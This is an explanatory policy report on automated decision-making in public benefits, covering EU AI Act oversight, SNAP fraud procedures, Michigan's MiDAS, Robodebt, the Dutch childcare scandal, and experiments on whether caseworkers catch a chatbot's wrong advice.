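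But human oversight is only one of the Act's safeguards. Providers must also manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Removing the officer would not make the tool more accurate, and paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, so evidence that officers miss most errors is a reason to redesign the system. For example, the software could withhold its figure for the mother's income until the officer has calculated one, so that the officer has an independent result to compare.

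This reply is persuasive only if someone measures how well the oversight works. Suppose a provider plants 100 errors in a test, and officers with 15 minutes per case catch 70 of them. A housing office then buys the tool and gives its officers three minutes per case, and they miss 80 of every 100 wrong recommendations. The provider can still point to its test, and the office can still point to its trained staff.

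The Act does not expressly require providers or deployers to measure how often human reviewers catch errors under real working conditions. Technical standards still in development could require this of providers, and the Commission must issue guidelines on Article 14 and on deployers' duties in Article 26. Unless the standards or guidelines set a test of actual performance, a provider may be able to argue that clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button are enough.

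## Fraud flags and referrals: when suspicion becomes an accusation

Fraud is harder to prove than most facts in a benefits case because it depends on what a person knew and intended. An overpayment is fraud only if the person got the money by lying or by deliberately hiding something. Software can find that the mother of two reported less pay than her employer recorded, but the difference does not show whether she hid her extra shifts or misread the form.

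### From a flag to a penalty

A SNAP fraud case can go through five steps, although the order of the first three varies.

| Step | What happens | Must the state notify her? | Can she get a hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software signals a mismatch or a high risk score | No | No |
| Investigation | Someone gathers evidence, perhaps by questioning her or her manager | No, though she may receive requests for documents | Only if the state acts on her benefits |
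| Referral | The agency passes the case to fraud investigators or a prosecutor | No | Only if the state acts on her benefits |
| Finding of fraud | A hearing official or a court decides that she broke the rules on purpose | Yes, before the hearing | Yes, before the finding |
| Penalty | The state bars her from SNAP, or a court sentences her | Yes | No separate one, because the penalty follows from the finding |

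The state can also demand repayment without alleging fraud, and she can contest that demand at a fair hearing.

Agencies use terms such as "referral" and "investigation" inconsistently, which makes their statistics hard to interpret. Between January 2020 and December 2022, Michigan's unemployment agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and 2.1 million fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Staff closed nearly all the referrals after a manual review. The agency closed about 73 percent of the investigations, partly through rules built into its software, so some may have involved no investigator.

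### Harm before any decision

Notice and hearing rights mostly depend on a decision, but a fraud flag can stop someone's payments before the agency makes one. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes a case from California early in the pandemic, drawing on a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center. A Thomson Reuters product called Fraud Detect flagged 1.1 million of ten million unemployment claims as suspicious, and the state suspended payments on all 1.1 million. It later cleared more than 600,000. Those claimants lost their income during the suspension, although the state had not decided that they had done anything wrong.

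SNAP's rules leave a smaller gap. People have 90 days to request a fair hearing over any loss of benefits, as well as any action by the state, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile. If a flag delays the mother's renewal and her food aid lapses, she can request a hearing without waiting for a denial letter. But she may not know that a flag caused the delay. If a referral leads only to more questions, she has little to appeal, and an investigator may later use her answers as evidence against her.

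Two rules covered earlier offer some protection. Agencies must verify certain data matches before cutting benefits, and the White House budget office presumes that fraud detection is high-impact AI. Neither rule requires the state to tell someone they are under suspicion.

### How SNAP proves an intentional violation

SNAP's term for fraud by a recipient is "intentional program violation". The State of Connecticut's *Intentional Program Violation* summarizes the federal definition, which includes deliberately making a false statement, withholding facts or trafficking in benefits. Under 7 CFR 273.16, a state should start disqualification proceedings or refer a case for prosecution when it has enough documentary evidence that someone broke the rules on purpose (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005). A risk score is poor evidence of intent. A wage record is better evidence, but it shows only what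 the person earned, not whether they meant to break the rules.

The state then holds an administrative disqualification hearing, which is separate from a fair hearing. The state must give the mother at least 30 days' written notice, describe the evidence and tell her where she can examine it. She may refuse to answer questions. The state has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that she committed the violation and intended to. This standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt." Until the official decides, the state must determine her household's eligibility the same way it would for any other household.

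The state would therefore need to show that she was required to report the extra shifts, knew this, and chose not to report them. Between renewals, many households have to report higher pay only if their income passes a set limit, so she may not have broken any rule.

A first violation usually bars a person from SNAP for a year, a second for two years and a third for life. Her children could still receive food aid, but the state would count all her income when calculating the amount. The state could also recover the overpayment faster. It can generally take 20 percent of a household's monthly benefit after an intentional violation, compared with 10 percent after an honest mistake. From a $400 benefit, it would take $80 instead of $40. She could not get the finding reversed at a fair hearing and would have to go to court.

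These protections are much weaker if people don't use them, and the state can offer her a waiver that lets her accept the penalty without a hearing. Someone other than her caseworker must first review the evidence, but that reviewer hears only the state's side. A 2022 study by the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, cited by Gilman, found that 44.8 percent of people accused of food stamp fraud nationally waived their hearings, and 67 percent in Colorado. Some were presumably guilty, but others may have signed because they had no lawyer or feared prosecution. The waiver rate doesn't show how many people were in each group.

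The same study found that Colorado judges accepted weak evidence as proof of intent, such as a signature on a complex 16-page application. Every applicant signs the form, so by this standard almost any reporting mistake could count as fraud.

### When the case becomes criminal

Fraud cases can move from the benefits office to the criminal courts. Gilman points out that people have no right to a free lawyer in the administrative case, yet prosecutors can use its finding against them. Some agencies threaten prosecution to get people to admit fault and accept civil penalties. In California, prosecutors can bring a felony charge over as little as $400 in undue benefits, about one month of the mother's food aid. A California study found that most welfare fraud convictions involved unreported income of about $164 a month per household member.

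An accusation can also affect someone's immigration status or appear in a background check years later. Gilman therefore wants agencies to speak of a "possible overpayment" until a human adjudicator has found intent. This change would be easy to make and would reduce the harm from mistaken flags. But Gilman would let the adjudicator find intent on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that intent is more likely than not. SNAP already requires stronger proof, so adopting Gilman's standard there would make fraud easier to establish.

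### MiDAS: from mismatched records to fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used one automated process to flag suspected fraud, investigate it and decide whether it had occurred. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old system. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

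MiDAS appears to have been a rules engine, not a model trained on past fraud. Much of what is known about it comes from a 2019 appeals court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which described the plaintiffs' allegations before any trial. By Gilman's account of that opinion, the process had four stages:

1. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported for each week with what their employers had reported for each quarter. It spread the quarterly pay evenly across the weeks.
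2. If the figures differed, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply.
3. If the claimant did not reply, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.
4. The agency ended any remaining benefits and automatically demanded repayment, interest and a penalty. The total could reach four times the original benefits.

Suppose the mother had earned $450 a week for seven weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefits for the other six. Her employer would have reported $3,150. Dividing that by 13 weeks gives about $242 a week, so MiDAS would have counted her as having earned pay in the six weeks when she had truthfully reported none.

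A claimant might never have seen the questionnaire, because MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years and people who had long since found work had no reason to check their old accounts. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them to look. It later sent letters demanding money without giving the facts behind the finding, often to the wrong address. Most people learned of the finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. More than 90 percent of calls to the agency's help line went unanswered.

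The state collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages. Its annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. People lost homes and struggled to find work with a fraud finding on their record. Gilman gives two figures for bankruptcies, more than 1,000 and more than 11,000, so the true number is uncertain. The state also criminally charged 186 people, but dropped the charges in 2017.

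### What Michigan found when it checked

The agency used MiDAS to make fraud findings without human backup until August 2015, according to Government Technology. The agency and the US Labor Department then re-examined some of the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 findings reviewed, or 93 percent, were not fraud. The review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that US Representative Sander Levin called for a review of the rest.

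The state finished a larger review in August 2017 of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the cases the computer decided alone from those an investigator had also handled.

| Who handled the original case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
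|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent, or about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent, or about 9,900 |

The first row is probably the source of the common claim that MiDAS accused about 40,000 people in two years, although one person could have several cases. The 85 percent figure is a better estimate of MiDAS's error rate than 93 percent because it covers many more cases.

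In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the state owed them money. In others, the agency discovered that people had not earned the reported wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. An earlier progress report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), said that 5 percent of the reversals up to then involved no overpayment, and that the state owed refunds in 13 percent. MiDAS was therefore much worse at identifying fraud than overpayments. Refunds eventually came to $20.8 million.

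The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators helped, but it does not show how much. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags were wrong in both groups, and investigators confirmed all 15 real frauds. For 44 percent of their findings to be wrong, they must have approved about 12 of the wrong flags and stopped the other 73, or about 86 percent. But the agency may have sent them cases with stronger evidence. If only 44 percent of those flags were wrong to begin with, investigators could have approved every one and produced the same figure. We can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth, because the state's numbers leave out the cases that investigators dropped.

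Even if the favorable explanation is right, more than four in ten fraud findings that an investigator had handled were not upheld when reviewed again.

### *Cahoo* and *Bauserman*

The claimants in *Cahoo* sued state officials and three contractors in 2017. In 2019 the federal appeals court let their due process claim against the officials proceed. In 2020 the trial court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, because people's experiences differed too much. It also dismissed SAS, one of the contractors, from the case, finding that the company's software had not decided claims or imposed penalties.

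The officials won in 2023. To recover damages from individual officials, the remaining plaintiffs had to show that the agency's procedures violated clearly established law, and they had not done so, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Gilman reports that the court saw the fraud findings as "collection issues for prior payments, not a termination of current benefits". The court criticized letting a computer program make findings about a claimant's intent, but considered it bad policy rather than a clear constitutional violation. The two other contractors settled in 2024 for $120,000 and $60,000.

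This distinction between past and current payments matters for any system that searches old records. *Goldberg v. Kelly* protects people whose welfare is about to stop, but many of MiDAS's targets had finished claiming years earlier. They faced large debts, and the federal court was less certain what hearing they should have had before the state imposed those debts.

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in Michigan's own courts, went better for claimants. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that people can sue the state itself for damages when it violates their constitutional rights. They cannot sue if the state constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The vote was 4–3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*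 (2022). The state settled for $20 million in 2024. A separate $55 million settlement covers people who had to repay benefits before the agency had resolved their appeals.

In a 2017 settlement of a third lawsuit, Michigan agreed to stop automated fraud findings and have a person review each allegation. The legislature also passed a law that year requiring human involvement.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

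Australia's Robodebt scheme made almost the same arithmetic mistake as Michigan, on a larger scale. It compared welfare payments with annual tax records and averaged each person's yearly income across two-week periods. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would show her earning $1,000 every two weeks, including during the six months when she earned nothing.

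Staff had previously examined such mismatches, but under Robodebt the government sent debt notices without that check. People had to repay or prove from old pay records that they owed nothing. Gilman reports that some unknowingly admitted a debt by clicking "next" on the website. About 526,000 people received notices before the government ended the scheme in November 2019, after a court challenge. It later promised refunds to more than 380,000 of them. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

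From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help find fraud in childcare benefits, and nationality was one of its factors. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, officials reviewed high-scoring applications by hand but were not told why the scores were high. Parents could not find out what they had done wrong or which document was missing, yet they had to prove their innocence.

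The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and ordered many to repay thousands of euros. It often demanded repayment of a full year's benefit over a small error, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Gilman cites research finding that the government could not show wrongful intent in 94 percent of cases. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

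### Whether the missing human was the main fault

A lack of human review made matters worse in Michigan and Australia, but it was probably not the main fault in either. An Australian official who used the same yearly average would have calculated the same false debt. Dutch officials did review cases, but the injustice still lasted for years. In all three countries, the agency treated a discrepancy or suspicion as proof and left people to disprove it, often without showing them the evidence.

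Agencies also resisted objections from people inside the system. One Michigan judge wrote that the agency's evidence in a case "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". According to the Detroit Free Press, managers complained about critical judges to a senior official, who then pressured the judges.

Removing people increased the number of accusations. Suspected fraud cases in Michigan rose fivefold in a year, far more than a small investigation unit could have handled. An investigator could also have phoned the mother and asked which weeks she worked, but under MiDAS that question was left to a form she might never see.

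But a reviewer who followed Michigan's rules would still have had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Abolishing that rule would have prevented many false findings even if the software had kept deciding cases alone. SNAP's requirement that the state prove intent addresses the problem more directly than a reviewer's signature does, if hearing officials enforce it.

### The case for automated detection

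Too little screening also does harm. During the pandemic, criminal groups used stolen identities to file large numbers of unemployment claims. The Government Accountability Office estimated national losses at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of benefits paid. Michigan may have lost up to $8.5 billion between March 2020 and September 2021, but it avoided paying an estimated $43.7 billion in fraudulent claims, according to Michigan Public (2021).

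Some of the losses occurred because automated checks ran too late. For six weeks in spring 2020, a sequencing error at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency let people receive a first payment before fraud screening software had processed their claims. An audit later found that the state had overpaid more than $6 billion on claims it should have flagged for review (Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023)).

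Checks for stolen identities are easier to justify than MiDAS's findings because they concern who filed the claim, not what an honest worker intended. They also protect victims of identity theft, since a false claim in a victim's name might block the real one.

Good targeting can spare honest claimants too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. To find 60 of them by random checks, an agency would have to examine about 6,000 claims, including 5,940 honest ones. If 60 of the fraudulent claims are among the 1,000 with the highest risk scores, the agency can find the same number while examining only 940 honest claims. Checking every claim burdens even more honest people. In 2025 the Social Security Administration delayed claims made by phone to screen them, and found two out of 110,000 that were very likely fraudulent.

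Yet 94 percent of the people that useful score flags would be innocent. The score could justify checking their claims promptly, but not suspending all their payments. The agency would also need to test what raises the score. Gilman reports that some states flag several unemployment claims from one address, which may come from a criminal group but can also come from a homeless shelter or a three-generation household.

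## One benefit termination under each set of rules

A person can also lose a benefit by mistake when nobody suspects her of wrongdoing. Suppose the mother of two has reported every shift and still qualifies for $400 a month. An AI tool links her file to the wages of another woman with the same name, who works at a warehouse 200 miles away, and recommends ending the benefit. The wage record shows a different Social Security number, but the caseworker approves the recommendation in 40 seconds without opening the record. The letter she receives includes standard appeal instructions, but its only explanation is that her income exceeds the limit.

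The table applies the rules to four versions of this case. In the first, she receives SNAP from a state office. In the second, the Social Security Administration pays her Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for low-income people who are elderly or disabled. In the last two, a town in the EU pays her housing benefit, either today or after December 2, 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to cover benefits systems. The last column assumes that the town introduces the tool after that date, since an older tool could have until August 2030 to comply.

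| Question | State SNAP office | Social Security (SSI) | EU town today | EU town after December 2, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the system recommend this? | Yes, if USDA has approved the tool | Yes, with the White House memo's safeguards if the tool is high-impact | Yes, if an official genuinely decides or a law authorizes automation | The same, and the tool must meet the high-risk requirements |
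| Must a person decide first? | Yes, a merit caseworker | Not always, if the wages come from a payroll data company | Yes, unless a law authorizes automation | The same, and the town must appoint a competent overseer |
| What must the letter say? | The action, the reason, her appeal rights and whether payments can continue | The same, plus the effect on her payment | National law decides; she can request a GDPR explanation if the decision was solely automated | National law decides; she can request an AI Act explanation even if an official decided |
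| Must it mention AI? | No | No, but it must name the payroll data company | Not under the GDPR, though national law may require it | The town must tell her, but not necessarily in the letter |
| Who hears the challenge? | An impartial state hearing official | Agency staff, then an administrative law judge | The national appeal body; a data protection authority handles complaints about the system | The same, plus the AI regulator |
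| Do payments continue? | Yes, if she appeals within the notice period, usually 10 days | Yes, if she appeals within 60 days, but only until the first appeal decision | Only if national law provides for it | The same |
| What if the agency breaks the rules? | A hearing official can restore her benefit, and a court can enforce due process | The agency or a court can restore her payments, but she can't sue over the memo itself | The authority can stop the system, and a court can award compensation | The AI regulator can also act, with penalties set by national law |

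### The 40-second approval

In the SNAP office, the caseworker's approval satisfies the staffing rule because a civil servant made the change. But in the EU town, a court could find that such a quick approval was not meaningful involvement, which would make the decision solely automated. The town would then need a law authorizing the decision, and the mother could demand that an official reconsider it.

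Social Security requires the least human involvement, even though it is the only one of the two US agencies bound by the White House memo. Under a rule that took effect in March 2025, it collects wage data every month from a payroll data company, with the recipient's permission, which more than 97 percent of people give when asked. The Social Security Administration's *Use of Electronic Payroll Data To Improve Program Administration* (2024) explains that Congress let the agency use this data "without the need for verification by independent or collateral sources". Some commenters wanted the agency to treat the data only as a lead for further investigation. It refused, arguing that extra checks would delay changes and cause the improper payments Congress wanted to prevent.

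The exchange matches all nine digits of the Social Security number, so a shared name alone would not cause the mistake. It could still happen if the warehouse recorded the other woman's pay under the mother's number. Under the Social Security Administration's staff manual, *Automated Wage and Employment Information from Payroll Data Providers* (2025), the next step depends on whether the mother's file already lists a job. If it lists only the supermarket, the warehouse's employer number does not match, and the system creates a task for a technician. If her file has no wage entries, the system adds the wages and sends the notice itself. A recipient with no job on file therefore gets less human scrutiny, even though sudden full-time pay should look most unusual for her.

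The agency cannot say how often the system gives someone a stranger's wages. It tested the data on more than 40,000 wage reports, but all of them came from people who had uploaded their own pay stubs, so the test could only show whether the amounts agreed.

Social Security does have a good rule for correcting this mistake. If the mother says the wages are not hers, staff must not ask her for pay stubs from the warehouse. They look for other evidence and accept her statement unless primary wage evidence refutes it. SNAP's notice and hearing rules don't include this instruction, so she may have to persuade the hearing official that she never worked at the warehouse.

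### What would help her find the mistake

A state could argue that "your income exceeds the limit" is a reason, which is all the SNAP rule requires. A court that followed Alaska's *Baker* decision would probably disagree, because the sentence doesn't let her check the wages. Other requirements for the letter would not help much. The *SNAP Model Notice Toolkit* from USDA's Food and Nutrition Service says a termination letter must explain how to avoid the cut or get benefits back, where that is possible. Montana DPHHS's manual, *Notice of Adverse Action*, also requires the letter to cite the specific regulations. A letter could meet both requirements without telling her that the wages came from a warehouse where she has never worked.

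She can find out by asking for her file. Under the SNAP hearing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), the state must give her, for free, the materials she needs to decide whether to request a hearing. The hearing official may not rely on records that she has no opportunity to challenge. The state therefore could not defend the termination with the tool's confidence score for the match if it kept that score secret from her.

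Social Security must name the payroll data company because federal credit reporting law treats the wage data as part of a consumer report. The standard text says only that the agency "may have used" the data, and that the company "played no part in our determination". A separate notice, sent when the agency starts receiving wage data from an employer, is more useful because it names that employer. If the mother reads that the agency now receives her wage data from the warehouse, she can report the mistake immediately.

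After December 2027, the EU town must disclose its use of AI, but it would have to name the warehouse only if she asked for an explanation or national law required it. For this mistake, the employer's name would help her more than a statement that the town used AI.

### How long the payments last

If she doesn't appeal until day 40, her SNAP payments will normally have stopped, but she can get her SSI payments reinstated while she appeals. The Social Security Administration's regulation, *Notice of intended action affecting recipient's payment status*, still gives SSI recipients only 10 days to appeal and keep their payments, unless they have a special reason for being late. A 2023 settlement in *Amin v. Kijakazi* extended this to 60 days, according to Nassau Suffolk Law Services, a legal aid organization. The settlement followed complaints that people had lost benefits because the agency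 failed to process their appeals on time.

SSI's protection can end sooner, however. The Social Security Administration's *Due Process Protections* (2025) says payments continue only until the agency decides the first appeal, called reconsideration. She can question witnesses at that stage, but the decision-maker works for the agency, and if she loses, her payments stop before an administrative law judge hears the case. SNAP payments can continue until an impartial hearing official decides, unless her approval period runs out first. SNAP's rules are therefore better for someone who appeals promptly but needs an independent official to notice the mistake, though SSI's are better for someone who appeals late.

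### Changing one fact at a time

If nobody clicks "approve" and the system sends the letter itself, the SNAP office breaks the merit staffing rule. The mother loses only the caseworker's 40-second review and keeps her rights to notice, a hearing and continued payments. For Social Security, the payroll exchange already allows this. In *Letter to Kilolo Kijakazi, Acting Commissioner of the Social Security Administration*, two members of Congress, Larson and Davis, objected to the change and pointed out that technicians used to review commercial wage data before entering it. In the EU, removing the human approval strengthens her position under Article 22, because the town can no longer claim that an official decided. The AI Act would still require oversight of the system, but not approval of each termination.

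Now suppose the same mistake and lost benefit came from a rules engine that treats two people as the same if their names match. SNAP's staffing, notice and hearing rules would still apply, and so would the GDPR. The White House memo would not cover the tool, and the AI Act probably wouldn't either. If it doesn't, the mother in the EU would lose the competent overseer, the assessment of effects on her rights, the disclosure that the town used AI, and the explanation under Article 86 of the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR would not help her either if an official genuinely made the decision. The memo and the AI Act would probably not cover a system like Michigan's MiDAS.

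A fraud referral removes most of her individual rights in the US, at least at first. If the caseworker sends the case to investigators without changing her payments, there is no cut to explain or appeal. SSI's notice rules likewise cover only reductions, suspensions and terminations. But if she gave permission for the payroll exchange, the agency will not impose certain penalties for errors in wages that the data company reported.

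If the state later tries to disqualify her from SNAP for fraud, she gets a hearing with a higher standard of proof. But once it has disqualified her, the state can cut the household's benefit without sending the ordinary advance notice, according to the current SNAP rule, the eCFR's *Notice of adverse action*. Separate fraud rules govern notice in that case. She therefore needs to contest the false wages at the fraud hearing rather than wait for a letter about the cut.

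In the EU, Article 22 may not apply to the referral if it has not yet significantly affected her. But after December 2027 the tool would probably still count as high-risk, so the provider's and the town's duties would apply. She could not use Article 86 until the town made a decision about her.

If she is instead a new applicant, she can still appeal a denial of SNAP or SSI, but she gets no advance notice or continued payments under either program. If the SNAP hearing decision takes the full 60 days, she could go without about $800 of food aid. The GDPR and the AI Act give her the same protection as an existing recipient, but they don't provide money while she waits.

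### The appeal, the tool and the unopened file

US law helps the mother most once an agency decides to cut her benefit. She can demand a usable reason, keep her payments if she acts in time, and ask someone to correct the decision. EU law focuses more on whether and how the town may use the system, so many of its conditions still apply if she is a new applicant or has been referred for suspected fraud.

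Each approach leaves some people without help. Suppose the tool confuses 100 recipients with other people, and 30 of them appeal. In a SNAP program, all 30 might keep their benefits and win their appeals, but the other 70 would lose their benefits, and no hearing official would have to order the state to fix the tool. An EU regulator could stop the town from using the tool. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain documents about an AI system through the AI regulator. Those documents might show that the tool often confuses people with common names. Stopping the tool would protect future claimants, but the 70 people who had not appealed would still need the town to reopen their cases.

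None of these rules requires the agency to measure whether the caseworker examined the file. They mostly require things that are easier to document. SNAP requires a civil servant, the White House memo requires trained operators, and the AI Act requires a competent overseer who can override the system. A well-trained civil servant with full authority to reject the match could meet all three requirements and still approve it in 40 seconds. The GDPR comes closest because a court can ask what the official considered, but usually only after someone complains.

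The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must keep the AI Act's logs for at least six months. If the logs record when the caseworker opened and approved the recommendation, they would show that the review took 40 seconds, but the Act does not expressly require the town to check. Even a 20-minute review would not prove that the caseworker had compared the two Social Security numbers. The town could test whether caseworkers compare the numbers by mixing known false matches into their queue and counting how many they reject, while making sure that no letters go out in those test cases.

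## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors? The experiments

An agency can plant false matches in a caseworker's queue to measure how many wrong recommendations the caseworker rejects. It also needs to know how many correct ones the caseworker rejects, because reviewers can introduce errors too.

In an invented example, a system recommends 10,000 terminations, of which 800 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong ones, so they stop 240 wrongful terminations. They also override 3 percent of the 9,200 correct recommendations, which leaves 276 people with a benefit they no longer qualify for. Wrongful terminations fall from 800 to 560, but total errors rise from 800 to 836.

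This review may still be worthwhile, because a wrongful termination usually does more harm than a wrongful continuation. Leaving staff time aside, the review does more good than harm if a wrongful termination is more than 1.15 times as bad as a wrongful continuation (276 divided by 240). Judging this requires both rates, since the catch rate alone omits the 276 new errors and the total doesn't show that 240 households kept their benefits.

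Agencies are more likely to know how often reviewers agree with the system, since software can count that automatically, but neither rate can be worked out from that figure. The three groups of reviewers below each override 516 recommendations, so each group agrees with the system 94.8 percent of the time.

| Reviewers (invented figures) | Wrongful terminations stopped | Correct terminations overridden | Errors remaining |
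|---|---|---|---|
| The group described above | 240 | 276 | 836 |
| A group that overrides only wrong recommendations | 516 | 0 | 284 |
| A group that overrides at random | 41 | 475 | 1,234 |

To tell these groups apart, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong. Few experiments with public officials have been set up that way.

### Benefits caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how 125 caseworkers responded to right and wrong advice about SNAP. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits in Los Angeles and averaged about four years' experience. They helped people apply for benefits but did not decide who got them.

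Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food aid rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. The questions were deliberately hard and covered topics that state eligibility workers often get wrong. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers prepared these suggestions in advance, so they could decide how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

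Advice helped on average, even when much of it was wrong. The control group answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Caseworkers whose chatbot was right 53 to 73 percent of the time scored 8 percentage points higher, and those whose chatbot was right at least 96 percent of the time scored 27 points higher.

The effect of a wrong suggestion is clearer on the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers received one. Caseworkers answered 38 percent of these correctly with no suggestion, 73 percent with a correct one and about 20 percent with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on the four easy questions, which at least three quarters of the control group had answered correctly. They cut accuracy on those by about two thirds, so many caseworkers must have gotten questions wrong that they could have answered correctly alone.

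These results are close to the two rates in the invented example. Caseworkers corrected about 20 percent of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 27 percent of the correct ones. But the figures don't transfer directly to terminations. A caseworker could reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong answer from the list, whereas rejecting a wrongful termination is enough to prevent it. The researchers also asked participants not to look anything up, while an official reviewing a real case could open the file.

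If the effects on those 35 questions held generally, a chatbot would raise caseworkers' average accuracy once it was right more than about a third of the time, because they did so badly without help. An agency could therefore truthfully report that a tool had made its staff more accurate, even though people with simple cases had become more likely to get a wrong answer.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is almost none. Caseworkers reported following its advice about 70 percent of the time, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to caseworkers' accuracy. The advice also did not prompt longer checking, since they typically spent 37 seconds on a question with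 a suggestion and 38 seconds on one without.

They also underused good advice. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65 percent on hard questions. Once the chatbot was about 80 percent accurate, further improvements raised caseworkers' scores by less and less. This is understandable, because people who can't judge a tool's quality have no good reason to trust it completely.

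The trial has several limits. About 37 percent of participants failed a strict attention check, although excluding them did not change the direction of the results. One of the researchers works for Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the study. Conditions were close to ideal, because experts had screened the suggestions and nobody had to work out how to phrase a question. Nava's own chatbot answered 85 percent of a sample of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76 percent when answering the same questions in its own words.

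Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarizes a report on the same project, which included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. It gives the average gain in accuracy as 40 percent, roughly equivalent to a rise of 21 percentage points from 49 percent. Caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less as the pilot went on.

### Do people defer to algorithms more than to experts?

People might follow wrong advice because a machine gave it, or because they would follow any confident adviser. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) compared these two explanations in three experiments in the Netherlands.

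Participants imagined sitting on a high school's board and having to choose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The scores and evaluations always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation.

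The table shows how many participants followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go. In the second and third experiments, that teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. The last two columns include only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants | Algorithm's score | Experts' score | Teacher with Dutch surname | Teacher with Moroccan surname |
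|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Most people in every group overrode the score. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the experts, and civil servants followed it less often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, in the sense of trusting an algorithm more than a person who gives the same advice.

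This result is encouraging about how people act once they have noticed a conflict. The written evaluation appeared next to the score, so nobody had to look for it. An official who would readily overrule a system after seeing that two Social Security numbers differ might still approve a false match in 40 seconds without opening the record.

The experiments also had no right answer. The teacher with the lowest score might really have been the weakest of the three, so the results can't show how often participants caught a wrong score or overrode a correct one. Participants also used the score only once. In aviation and medicine, where earlier researchers did find automation bias, people work every day with equipment that is usually right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could defer more as they get used to reliable systems.

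The second experiment is often cited for a different result, that people follow advice selectively when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned because they expected a difference in that direction. Most of the difference also came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. The share of them who followed it rose from 6.2 to 12.9 percent when the name was Moroccan, compared with a rise from 10.6 to 11.6 percent among participants who thought an algorithm had produced it. The gap between those two increases could be due to chance, but the experiment gives little reason to think that algorithms make the problem worse.

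Civil servants showed the reverse pattern and were less likely to let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go. They took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced because they were answering a survey from a government-owned panel. If the scandal explains the result, nobody knows how long its effect lasted.

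### Whether professionals correct discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested an assumption behind Article 14 of the AI Act, that human oversight can prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

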